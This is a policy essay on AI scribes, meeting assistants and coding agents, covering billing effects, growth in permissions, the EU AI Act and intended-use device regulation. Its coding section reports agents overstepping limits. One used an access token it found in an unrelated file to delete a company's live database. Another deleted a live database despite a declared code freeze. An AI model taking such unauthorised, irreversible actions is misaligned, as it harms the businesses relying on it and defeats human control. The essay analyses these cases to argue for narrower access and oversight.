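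Suppose the tired patient also takes prescribed tablets for high blood pressure. Managing a prescription can help justify a higher billing level. Say the doctor considers the dose aloud and keeps it the same, but would have been too busy to write that down. The scribe's fuller note then supports a bill the doctor had earned. If the patient only mentions the tablets and the scribe writes that the doctor reviewed them, the bill may be too high. The two notes could be identical, so a reader could tell which was true only by checking the recording.

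Researchers have mostly had to work without recordings. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. They used a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much billing changed after 698 doctors adopted a scribe and subtracts the change over the same period among 867 doctors who did not.

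The adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, uses these units to set its prices. At its 2025 rates, the increase was worth $3,044 a year per doctor. But the adopters also had 0.80 more visits a week, which would have raised their billing even if their coding had stayed the same. RVUs per visit, a better guide to coding intensity (the tendency to bill for more complex care), rose by 0.04, or about $1.30 at the same rates.

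The UCSF doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so the adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the researchers could not measure. Insurers did not reject a larger share of the adopters' claims, but this is weak evidence against overbilling because an insurer can pay an inflated bill without noticing. Holmgren and colleagues say further research must establish whether the extra RVUs reflect more care, accurate coding or overbilling.

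Rotenstein and colleagues found a smaller financial effect in a 2026 JAMA study of five academic health systems. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that visits rose by 1.7%, bringing in about $167 more per clinician per month, compared with about $254 at UCSF. The two results are not fully independent, since UCSF was one of the five systems. According to Mass General Brigham, another of the five, Rotenstein has served on an advisory board for Augmedix, which sells a scribe.

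*Administrative AI* (2026), which the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) published after a workshop with hospitals, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies, gives a much larger figure. At one hospital system using a scribe, visits by established patients billed at level 5, the highest, rose by 5%, and those at level 4 rose by 7%. Revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per provider per month. The figure comes from a report on the returns that customers of Suki, a scribe vendor, made from its product, and a vendor has good reason to showcase the customers that gained most.

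### Fuller records or overbilling

Before-and-after comparisons can make the effect of scribes look larger than it is. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six health systems that had announced they were adopting scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. But the analysis has no comparison group, scribes became common only towards the end of that period, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021.

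Trilliant Health's earlier research found that one common higher-level code rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits to doctors' offices between 2018 and 2023, whether or not the office had a scribe.

A popular AI scribe could cause overbilling without a conspiracy. If it selected the higher billing level whenever a visit fell between two, bills would rise at every hospital that used it. Trilliant Health considers fraud an unlikely explanation because it would require a conspiracy between software companies or among doctors at unrelated health systems. That may be right, but it applies only to deliberate fraud.

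Insurers blame the technology more directly. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* examined plans with about 62 million members, whose inpatient costs rose about 9% per member from 2023 to 2024. The association attributes roughly a fifth of that rise, or 1.8 percentage points, to more intensive coding without an increase in care. In September 2026, it estimated the cost of AI-backed billing tools at about $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

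The association's research shows that coding became more intensive, but provides much weaker evidence of the cause. Digital Health Insights points out that an association report linking up to $663 million of inpatient spending to AI-enabled coding did not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used. The inpatient figures also cover all hospital coding, most of which has little to do with AI scribes in consulting rooms.

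Hospitals say their records are simply getting better. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for health care finance staff, said the insurers' study appeared to conflate accurate documentation with "aggressive coding". The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to an ageing patient population and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. Riverside Health in Virginia told Healthcare Brew that its coding intensity rose after it adopted a scribe because its documentation "is more complete". These organisations benefit from higher payments, while insurers benefit from lower ones.

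The best support for the hospitals comes from a randomised trial. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes a 24-week study in which 66 practitioners started using a scribe at different, randomly chosen times. Professional coders reviewed the diagnosis codes and found that the codes improved significantly with the scribe. That suggests at least some of the additional coding is legitimate. However, the coders assessed the diagnoses, and a visit with a correct diagnosis can still be billed at too high a level.

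A researcher at Providence, an American health system, offered a third explanation. Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians* reports that billing rose as soon as clinicians began using a scribe, although they saw no more patients per day. The researcher suggested that the clinicians had more time for complex patients, who need more laboratory tests, scans and referrals. In that case, the higher bills would partly reflect additional care.

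PHTI argues that more intensive coding raises health costs even if every code is accurate, because insurers set their current prices when doctors' notes were less complete. Patients who pay a percentage of each bill would pay more for the same visit.

Some insurers have responded by automatically reducing high-level claims that look unusual. Small and rural practices that never bought an AI scribe could lose income from these reductions without having gained any from AI. Bills introduced in Missouri and Indiana in 2026 would restrict such reductions when insurers use AI to make them.

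The US Government Accountability Office concluded in its July 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* that the tools' effect on overall spending was uncertain and that their accuracy may be hard to verify. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is planning a study of Medicare claims that would separate the effect of extra visits from that of more intensive coding, though claims alone cannot show whether a code was justified.

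Billing is the clearest case of a change in purpose, because makers now sell scribes for a different reason. A language model that can summarise a visit can usually match it to billing codes too, and the tool needs no new permission if a person approves the code. *Policy brief*, an article on the coding arms race, contrasts earlier promises to save doctors time with a July 2025 announcement by the scribe maker Ambience Healthcare, which said its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". A hospital that buys a scribe to raise revenue may judge it by how much it adds to each bill, which gives the maker a reason to tune it to add more.

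### Meeting assistants that do the follow-up

Meeting assistants began with much the same job as a scribe. Zoom launched its AI Companion in September 2023, and its main functions included summarizing meetings. In March 2025 the company announced that the assistant would also identify tasks from meetings and help complete them, for example by scheduling a follow-up. Otter started as a transcription service. In 2023 it introduced a version for sales teams that could send call notes to a company's customer database, and in March 2025 it announced a voice-activated agent that could schedule meetings and draft emails.

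Suppose a salesperson says in a meeting, "We could probably do ten per cent off, but I'd have to ask", and the assistant leaves out the second half of the sentence. In the meeting notes, the mistake is easy to correct. If the assistant creates a task to prepare a discounted contract, a colleague may start work on it. If it updates the customer database, managers may plan around the lower price. If it emails the customer, the company may have to honour an offer the salesperson never made.

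The assistant makes the same error in each case, and a better model would make it less often. The harm depends on which systems the assistant can write to and whether anyone has to approve the result, so the most important change in these products is in what they are permitted to do. Their purpose has also widened, from keeping notes to doing the work that follows a meeting, but a customer may see connecting the assistant to the company's email as a small convenience.

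Companies often grant these permissions one at a time. An employee might allow access to a calendar in January, to email in March and to the customer database in June. Each request looks reasonable on its own, and the company may never consider whether a note-taker should have all three.

### Coding assistants that run commands

Coding tools have moved from suggesting to acting faster than scribes have, and their makers' announcements date the main steps.

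- **June 2021:** GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggested lines of code and whole functions as a programmer typed.
- **February 2025:** GitHub previewed an agent mode that could work through a task, correct its own errors and propose commands for the user to run. In the same month Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which could edit files, run tests and send finished code to a shared repository.
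- **May 2025:** GitHub announced an agent that could take on an assigned task in the background and return a draft for a person to review.

A suggested line of code has no effect until a programmer accepts it, but a command can take effect immediately, including on systems that customers are using.

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software that car rental businesses depend on. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Techzine reports that it was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it without instructions. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) relays the founder's account that the agent found an access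 token, which works much like a password for software, in an unrelated file. The agent used the token to delete the database in nine seconds.

Railway, the company that hosted the database, says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, the widest access it offers. Railway also offered narrower tokens that worked only for one project or one environment. If the agent's token had been limited to the staging environment, the live database would have survived the same command.

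Railway gave people who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent by software through its programming interface took effect immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, but Railway recovered the data. It now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's newer interface, which offers only a fixed set of tools. This limits the damage an agent can do, but Abdelwahab's claim that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool at the wrong time.

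An earlier incident shows why instructions are a poor substitute for access limits. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system was supposed to change, but the freeze had not removed the agent's access.

Coding tools have changed in capability, permission and purpose. Models have become much better at long tasks, makers have let them run commands, and companies now sell the tools to complete work as well as to help with typing. In the PocketOS case, though, a bad decision led to the loss of a database because the tool had permission to carry it out.

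| Tool | Capability | Permission | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing scribe | Little change needed | Little change while a person approves the codes | Changed most, from saving time to raising revenue |
| Meeting assistant | Some improvement needed | Changed most, with access to email, calendars and customer records | Widened from notes to follow-up work |
| Coding agent | Changed greatly | Changed greatly, from suggesting text to running commands | Changed from helping with code to completing tasks |

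### How the EU AI Act uses purpose

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers AI in many fields, including some that no product regulator oversees. Like medical device law, it relies heavily on intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. A provider is usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Evidence of that intent includes instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation. The definition in EU device law does not mention technical documentation, so a company's engineering records may count for more under the AI Act.

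The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Billing codes, ordinary meeting notes and general programming are not on the list. A meeting assistant could fall under Annex III if its maker sold it to evaluate employees' performance.

Article 6(3) makes exceptions for systems that would otherwise be on the list but do not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

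- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating documents.

The procedural and preparatory exceptions resemble the line between recording and recommending, and omissions are a problem for them too. The provider itself assesses whether an exception applies and must document that assessment before selling the system. No exception applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, reliability or behaviour.

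Under Article 25, a distributor, customer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system already on sale so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a disclaimer therefore has more legal force than the MHRA would allow it. Article 25 can also make customers responsible for capability creep, whereas under device law a doctor who uses a scribe for diagnosis does not change the scribe's status.

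The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models inside most scribes. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties depend on the model's capabilities, regardless of what the products built on it are for.

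There is no equivalent category for permissions, so a coding agent with access to a whole company's data does not become high-risk just because of that access. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and stop a system, but only if the system is already high-risk for another reason.

### A note-taker that begins to rank candidates

Suppose a company sells software that records job interviews and summarises them for recruiters. Because the company sells it for recruitment, the software is close to an Annex III use from the start. The company could argue that transcribing is a narrow procedural task and that summarising is preparatory work, since the recruiter still has to assess the candidate.

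An update then lets the software sort each candidate's answers under headings from the job description, such as "experience" and "teamwork". This is probably still preparation if the software only rearranges what the candidate said. If it also marks some answers as weak, it has begun to assess them.

The next update gives each candidate a score and ranks the shortlist. Annex III lists systems intended to evaluate candidates, and scoring people on their likely performance is profiling, so the exceptions no longer apply, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The maker would have to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep logs and design the software so people can oversee it. For recruitment systems, the maker checks its own compliance, much as the maker of a class I medical device does in Britain.

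An employer could produce the same ranking without any update by buying an ordinary meeting assistant and writing a template with the instruction, "Score this candidate out of ten and compare them with the others." The model already has the capability, and the assistant needs no new permission if it can read earlier interviews. The employer has changed only the assistant's purpose, but under Article 25 that could make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it probably doesn't know about.

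What counts as changing the intended purpose is less certain, because the definition refers to the provider's own materials. An employer that adopts the template for all its hiring has a weak defence, but a recruiter who types the request once may only have misused the product.

### What applies at the end of 2026

Most of this framework does not yet apply to the note-taker. The duties for recruitment systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days earlier. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which covers the negotiators' earlier deal, confirms that employment is among the postponed uses.

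| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on the interview note-taker |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work from biometric data | Applies since February 2025 | The maker cannot add a score for nervousness based on candidates' voices |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025, though older models have until August 2027 | The model's developer must give the maker information about it |
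| Marking AI-generated content | Applies since 2 December 2026 at the latest | May cover generated summaries, with an exception for standard editing help |
| High-risk duties for recruitment, including Articles 6(3) and 25 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | The maker can add ranking without yet meeting them |
| High-risk duties for AI in products under EU safety laws | Postponed to 2 August 2028 | None, though this group can include medical scribes that need outside certification |

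Other laws protect candidates in the meantime. Employers must not discriminate, and EU data protection law restricts decisions with significant effects that are made entirely by software. That restriction may not apply if a recruiter looks at the ranking before rejecting someone, although looking at it only as a formality should not be enough.

The delay could last longer for products already in use. Under the Act's transitional rule, a high-risk system on the market before the high-risk duties take effect must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A maker that adds ranking in 2027 could therefore keep selling that version without meeting them. After the deadline, as with medical devices, it would be hard to say when a series of small updates had become a significant change.

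## Can rules based on intended use keep up?

Medical device law and the EU's AI Act both start from what a maker intends its product to do. AI scribes and other tools often grow without their makers stating a new intention, so sceptics doubt that such rules can keep up. Their argument has four premises:

1. Legal duties attach to the purpose that a maker declares or reveals.
2. Products built on general-purpose models can do more than that purpose.
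3. A product's role in practice can grow without any new declaration.
4. Regulators seldom watch products that they class as outside their remit.

If these are true, the rules will miss some tools that influence diagnoses, treatment or other important decisions, as any rules would. It is harder to say how much they miss, and whether different rules would miss less without burdening every AI office assistant that can answer a medical question.

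### Testing the premises

The premise about purpose is mostly true, but a maker can reveal a purpose without stating it. The FDA can infer one from a product's design, and the TGA considers how a reasonable user would use the product. The TGA also lists functions that make a scribe likely to be a device, which is close to testing what the software does. A maker therefore cannot always escape regulation by staying silent. Still, the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, told the US health department that some companies intentionally design tools to fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, for example by avoiding explicit medical claims. This approach is most likely to work in Britain, where the legal definition lists only the maker's own materials.

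General-purpose models can do more than scribe makers advertise. Makers can use instructions and filters to narrow the finished product that doctors use, so rules based on intended use depend on how well those controls work. The MHRA's report on its February 2026 workshop about expanding products notes that a maker's intent does not always determine what a language model produces, especially without guardrails. Participants added that a low error rate can still put many patients at risk when a product is widely used. If a scribe added an unrequested diagnosis to one note in 500, and doctors used it for 50,000 consultations a day, 100 patients a day would have one in their notes.

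Users cause much of the growth that happens without a new declaration. A defender of the current rules could call this a problem for the medical profession, not for device law. Harradine lists clinical practice among the things the TGA does not regulate. A doctor who signs notes unread is answerable for them whatever the software's legal status, and a hospital can retrain its staff. The *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* from Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare similarly suggests that governance, oversight or training might handle some of the problems people raised better than national regulation would.

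That is a reasonable division of labour, but it depends on somebody noticing the habit. A doctor who no longer reads the drafts is unlikely to report it, and the hospital may find out only after a patient has been harmed.

The Australian review of scribes shows that regulators do sometimes watch products outside their remit. The TGA examined tools that their makers described as administrative and found that most of the popular ones were probably devices. Medical Forum reports that the TGA also considered complaints from users and the views of practitioners, consumer groups and software experts. But the review was a special project that took more than a year. Harradine describes health chatbots as having "no regulatory visibility or oversight", and in July 2026 the TGA was still deciding the scope of its chatbot review.

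Another Australian case supports the sceptics. In 2021 Australia excluded some digital mental health tools from device regulation, to avoid duplicating national standards it expected to cover them. Those standards are voluntary and apply to services, not products. The TGA has found only a few tools that meet all the exclusion's conditions, yet Harradine says stakeholders still believe it covers all digital mental health tools. A maker that misreads the exclusion has no reason to contact the regulator, so the mistake can last for years.

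The modest version of the sceptical argument is therefore right. Regulators can look past what a maker declares and beyond their usual remit, but they do so irregularly and often late.

### Concept, detection or enforcement

A rule can fail because its wording does not cover a product, because nobody notices that the product is covered, or because the regulator notices but does too little. Each failure needs a different remedy, so it helps to ask what would happen if the regulator knew all the facts.

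| Case | Would device law cover it if the regulator knew everything? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A scribe offers "insights" but carries a disclaimer | Yes in Great Britain and Australia | Detection and enforcement |
| A chat box answers diagnostic questions, but the maker never mentions diagnosis | Probably in Australia, probably not in Great Britain | Detection in Australia, the legal concept in Great Britain |
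| A replacement language model starts adding possible causes to notes | Not necessarily, because the maker did not intend it | The legal concept and detection |
| Doctors sign drafts without reading them | No, because the product's purpose is the same | Detection by the hospital |

The best-documented cases are scribes with features that the law already covers. Fifteen months passed between the TGA's report of unrequested diagnoses and the results of its scribe review, and no public enforcement case seems to have followed. A new definition of a medical device would not fix noncompliance. Harradine says many software devices still do not comply with Australian law despite long transition periods and education.

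On this evidence, detection and enforcement are bigger problems than the legal concept. But the evidence is somewhat one-sided, because a regulator looking for unregistered devices will count only products that meet its existing definition. It will leave out a chat box that falls just outside that definition, however many doctors rely on it.

The concept of intended use is weakest when a maker knows its product is being misused and tolerates it. Britain could fix much of this weakness without abandoning the concept by letting regulators treat a product's design and its maker's knowledge as evidence of purpose, as the FDA does.

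### The TGA's verdict and its critics

The TGA reviewed its own law and concluded in 2025 that the law was "largely appropriate" for the increasing use of AI. Harradine gives a figure of 91% for that finding, presumably the share of respondents who agreed. According to The Medical Republic, Duffy, head of the agency's product quality division, told the August 2026 conference that the agency planned no new regulations or legislation because the existing ones were flexible enough to refine.

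The TGA's main reason is that AI takes too many forms and has too many uses for each kind to have its own set of rules. A rule about purpose can apply to a product that nobody has invented yet. The TGA's proposed refinements mostly concern who is responsible. It wants to review whether the legal meaning of "supply" properly covers online access to software, and who should answer for an unlawful output that the company deploying the system did not know about. These questions matter a great deal for scribes, since calling one a medical device achieves little if regulators cannot identify a responsible company and act against it.

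Parts of the TGA's report are harder to reconcile with its verdict. The agency acknowledges that nobody has yet tested its framework against devices that change constantly. Australian rules also put software that predicts the course of a disease in a low-risk class, which requires no independent assessment before sale. Yet doctors increasingly use such predictions to decide who gets treatment, and some respondents thought the classification might no longer be appropriate. The TGA postponed any change until it has more information and other countries are considering the same step.

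Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare was less satisfied with the law. It heard from more than 12,000 people over a year, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises the Commission's recommendations, which include updating the definition of a medical device to clarify when it covers software. The Commission also says some products that makers now self-classify as class I may need more oversight before hospitals use them, and it wants fines for makers that break the rules. These are still proposals, and the government will respond separately, according to the page for the Commission's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026).

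In the Commission's call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. This figure is not directly comparable with Australia's 91%, because the two groups answered different questions about different laws, and people who reply to consultations are rarely a representative sample.

Some critics want a product's function to decide its regulatory status. In The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, Enrico Coiera, a professor of health informatics at Macquarie University, said that a readout of a conversation is only a record, but that choosing what goes into a summary is "making decisions" and subject to regulation. The Royal College of Physicians later argued much the same in Britain. This approach would bring nearly every scribe under device law, and the TGA did not adopt it.

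Participants in the MHRA's workshop also thought a product's actual function and risks should ultimately decide its status. Blatti's argument about summarising tools in the EU depends on function too.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has the opposite worry. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (February 2025), he argued that treating tools as devices because of their advanced analytical capabilities could conflict with the law's original intent, which was to regulate them by their clinical use. Such a policy could also keep useful tools out of patient record systems, where they can combine several kinds of data. The FDA has since relaxed parts of its decision support policy.

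Software companies disagree about how much regulation would cost them. Jessica White of Best Practice, which makes practice management software, told The Medical Republic that some start-ups do not have $100,000 to spend on meeting the requirements. Emma Hossack, who leads the Medical Software Industry Association, said going on the Australian register is "not especially onerous". Both could be right, since a cost that is trivial for Microsoft could put a company run by two doctors out of business.

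### What else could trigger legal duties

Lawmakers could base duties on something other than the maker's intended use. Each alternative would cover products that current rules miss, but would also burden some harmless ones.

| Trigger | What it would catch | Harmless products or users it would burden | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual function | Recommendations that the maker never advertised | General assistants that can answer medical questions | Regulators and test laboratories |
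| Capability | Almost any tool built on a modern language model | Plain note-takers and letter editors | Model developers and specialist evaluators |
| Permissions | Tools that can order, prescribe or send messages | Appointment reminders and other routine automation | Hospital IT departments and record system vendors |
| Observed use | Reliance on advice that the maker did not intend to give | Products that a few customers misuse | Makers with logs and hospitals with audits |
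| Buyer's duties | Local changes, such as new templates and connections | Small practices with little technical help | Health service inspectors |

A regulator could classify a scribe by its function, running it on scripted consultations and treating it as a device if it made recommendations, whatever its maker claimed on its website. Swedish inspectors included simulated consultations when they examined Tandem's scribe. Because a language model's output varies between runs, the law would need a threshold for how often a scribe could make recommendations before it counted as a device. Even if a scribe added no diagnosis in 300 test consultations, it could still add one in up to about 1% of consultations, at 95% confidence.

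The rule would also have to exclude general assistants, or a company that sold an email editor might need clinical evidence for it. It could cover only products sold for clinical work, but that would bring back intended use in a broader form. A test of function is therefore more useful for finding hidden purposes than for completely replacing intended use.

Stricter tests may also lead makers to remove useful functions. *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, says developers of decision-support software already leave out time-sensitive alerts and specific probabilities to avoid having their software classed as a medical device. Its evidence on probabilities is a 2025 study done before the FDA relaxed its policy on some risk scores. Removing an alert makes a tool less useful, but whether patients are worse off depends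 on how often the alert would have been right.

A model's capability is a poor trigger for medical device duties because the same model can run both a note-taker and a diagnostic tool. It makes more sense as a basis for duties on the model's developer, which is how the EU's AI Act uses it. The developer could test once how well its model handles medical questions and share the results with every scribe maker that uses the model.

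**Permissions** are easier to check than intentions. An IT department can list which systems a scribe can write to and see when that list grows. A rule based on permissions would catch a scribe that orders tests by itself, but would miss one that only suggests a wrong diagnosis. The rule should also account for how much an action could harm a patient, as the FDA does with its two axes for autonomy and harm. Otherwise, it would treat sending an appointment reminder the same as writing a prescription.

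One American proposal would regulate tools by their autonomy. In a piece published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman calls on Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight. The office, funded by developers' fees, would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. Bodies that oversee doctors' training and hospital quality would help set the benchmarks. This would suit software that acts alone, but developers might avoid certification by adding a token approval button.

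Of the available triggers, observed use is the closest match for capability creep, because it depends on what a tool has become in practice. A rule might require a maker to investigate when more than 5% of sessions include requests for clinical advice, and then to block those requests or seek approval.

Observed use would be an unfair test of a product's legal status, because a few customers could suddenly turn a maker's note-taker into a medical device. It works better as a trigger for an investigation. The rule would also have to require makers to keep and examine usage records, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by not looking. Those records contain sensitive patient information, so keeping counts of request types would often be safer than keeping full conversations.

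### The NHS supplier registry

Hospitals and practices can impose conditions on a scribe even if device law does not cover it. NHS England has tried to organise this through a national registry. It published a list of 19 suppliers on 15 January 2026, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026), and its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 by July. In Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*, Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, called the registry a "tactical response" to the NHS's use of scribes.

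To join NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, suppliers had to hold class I device status, complete the NHS's standard assessment for digital technology and provide evidence of benefit in the kind of care they wanted to serve. Under the second version of NHS England's guidance, suppliers must also add safeguards that prevent misuse and keep the output within the intended use. Device law does not require such safeguards for ordinary note-taking tools.

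The registry is much weaker as a check on whether suppliers tell the truth, because they certify themselves and NHS England only checks that applications are complete. NHS England endorses none of the products and leaves all assurance to local organisations. The requirement for class I status also fits awkwardly with the MHRA's July guidance, under which makers no longer need to register a scribe that only summarises as a device. NHS England said in a letter issued with that guidance that the registry will remain available. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* notes that a third version of the buyers' guidance appeared on the same day.

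NHS England's second version gave buyers good questions for detecting creep. They should ask whether the screen prompts the user with treatments or next steps, and whether the user controls what goes into other systems. It also told them to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. If a hospital asked these questions again after every update, it could catch changes that the manufacturer never announced.

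Most buyers would struggle to test updates well on their own. If 100 hospitals used the same scribe and each spent two days testing an update, they would spend 200 days learning much the same thing. A national team could run the common tests once and leave each hospital to check its own templates and connections. Participants in the MHRA's workshop suggested a related idea, a light system that would make all products used in healthcare visible to a regulator without requiring the full quality controls of device law.

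The National Commission wants contracts to set out what the maker and the healthcare provider must each do, so that frontline staff do not carry all the responsibility once a product is in use. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale it now needs. Her point applies strongly to scribes, because doctors often choose them on a colleague's advice and may never consult the registry.

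Full device status would not necessarily give buyers much more evidence. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) says randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of AI devices cleared in the US. It also argues that federal regulators undervalue transparency rules for clinical AI. Coiera similarly suggested that scribe makers publish their products' error rates and the kinds of error they make. A doctor who knew that a scribe often left out medicines would know to check for them.

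### Gottlieb's proposal for hospital-built models

Some hospitals build AI tools for themselves. They have no need to advertise these tools, so regulators have less evidence of their intended use. The TGA's report also identifies software that an institution develops only for its own use as a challenge to existing rules on supply.

According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Gottlieb used a 2026 opinion piece in JAMA Health Forum to propose that Congress create separate rules for models developed and used by academic medical centres, which combine patient care with research and teaching. He argues that the law should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

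The proposal would make the legal rules for a model depend partly on who builds it and where they use it. There is a good case for this, because a teaching hospital can compare a model's suggestions with what later happened to its patients, and its own staff can withdraw a bad update the same day. The maker of a commercial scribe may never learn what happened to a patient.

The hospital would be judging its own work, and a centre that had spent years building a model might be slow to admit that the model gave poor advice. The framework would therefore need some outside review. It would also need a clear rule about sharing. If a university hospital lent its diagnostic scribe to a small rural clinic, the clinic's patients might differ from those in the original tests, and the clinic might have nobody who could spot a problem. The main reason for treating an academic centre's model differently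 would then no longer apply.

The University of California's health system (UC Health), which has six academic health centres, proposed regulatory sandboxes to the US health department in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026). A sandbox lets organisations try a product under a regulator's supervision before all the usual rules apply. Britain's National Commission recommends both sandboxes and staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to L-plates for learner drivers. Under staged authorisation, new models would start under close supervision, possibly in hospitals that had shown they could manage them, and gain wider permission as evidence accumulated.

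A staged system could help with capability creep because each larger role would need a new decision. A hospital might let its AI scribe suggest tests for six months, compare the suggestions with doctors' choices, and only then ask the regulator to let it place orders. The system works only if the regulator is willing to refuse.

### If doctors turn to chatbots

Stricter rules for scribes could lead doctors to use worse tools. If a scribe isn't allowed to suggest causes for a patient's tiredness, the doctor can ask a general chatbot instead. The hospital may have no record of the exchange, and the doctor may paste in private information. The chatbot may also have less information about the patient than the scribe, which has the whole consultation.

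Such tools can give poor advice. AI chatbots recommended unnecessary tests in more than 90% of cases and inappropriate medicines in more than half, according to a 2025 University of Melbourne result quoted in Harradine's presentation. In another result, reported in February 2026, a health chatbot told people to stay at home or book a routine appointment in 51.6% of the cases that needed immediate hospital care. Newer models may do better. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, has put consumers' use of these tools on its list of health technology hazards, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

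None of this shows how many doctors would switch to a chatbot if the rules on scribes became stricter. The number matters because some would stop asking AI altogether. Suppose 100 doctors ask a scribe for a diagnosis, and it gives 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. If a new rule blocks the function, 30 of them might ask a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, which would give 24 correct answers and six wrong ones. Patients could be better or worse off, depending on how many of the other 70 doctors would reach the right diagnosis alone.

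The danger of displacement is a good reason not to regulate scribes in isolation, but a weaker reason to leave them unregulated, because general chatbots often escape device law in the same way, by giving medical advice without claiming a medical purpose. The TGA's planned review aims to address this by having makers either remove medical device functions from chatbots or put the products on the Australian register. The agency may find this hard to enforce against companies whose servers are overseas.

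Regulators could also reduce the temptation to switch by making approved advice easier to get. A doctor who could get a tested answer to a clinical question from the scribe would have less reason to open the other window.
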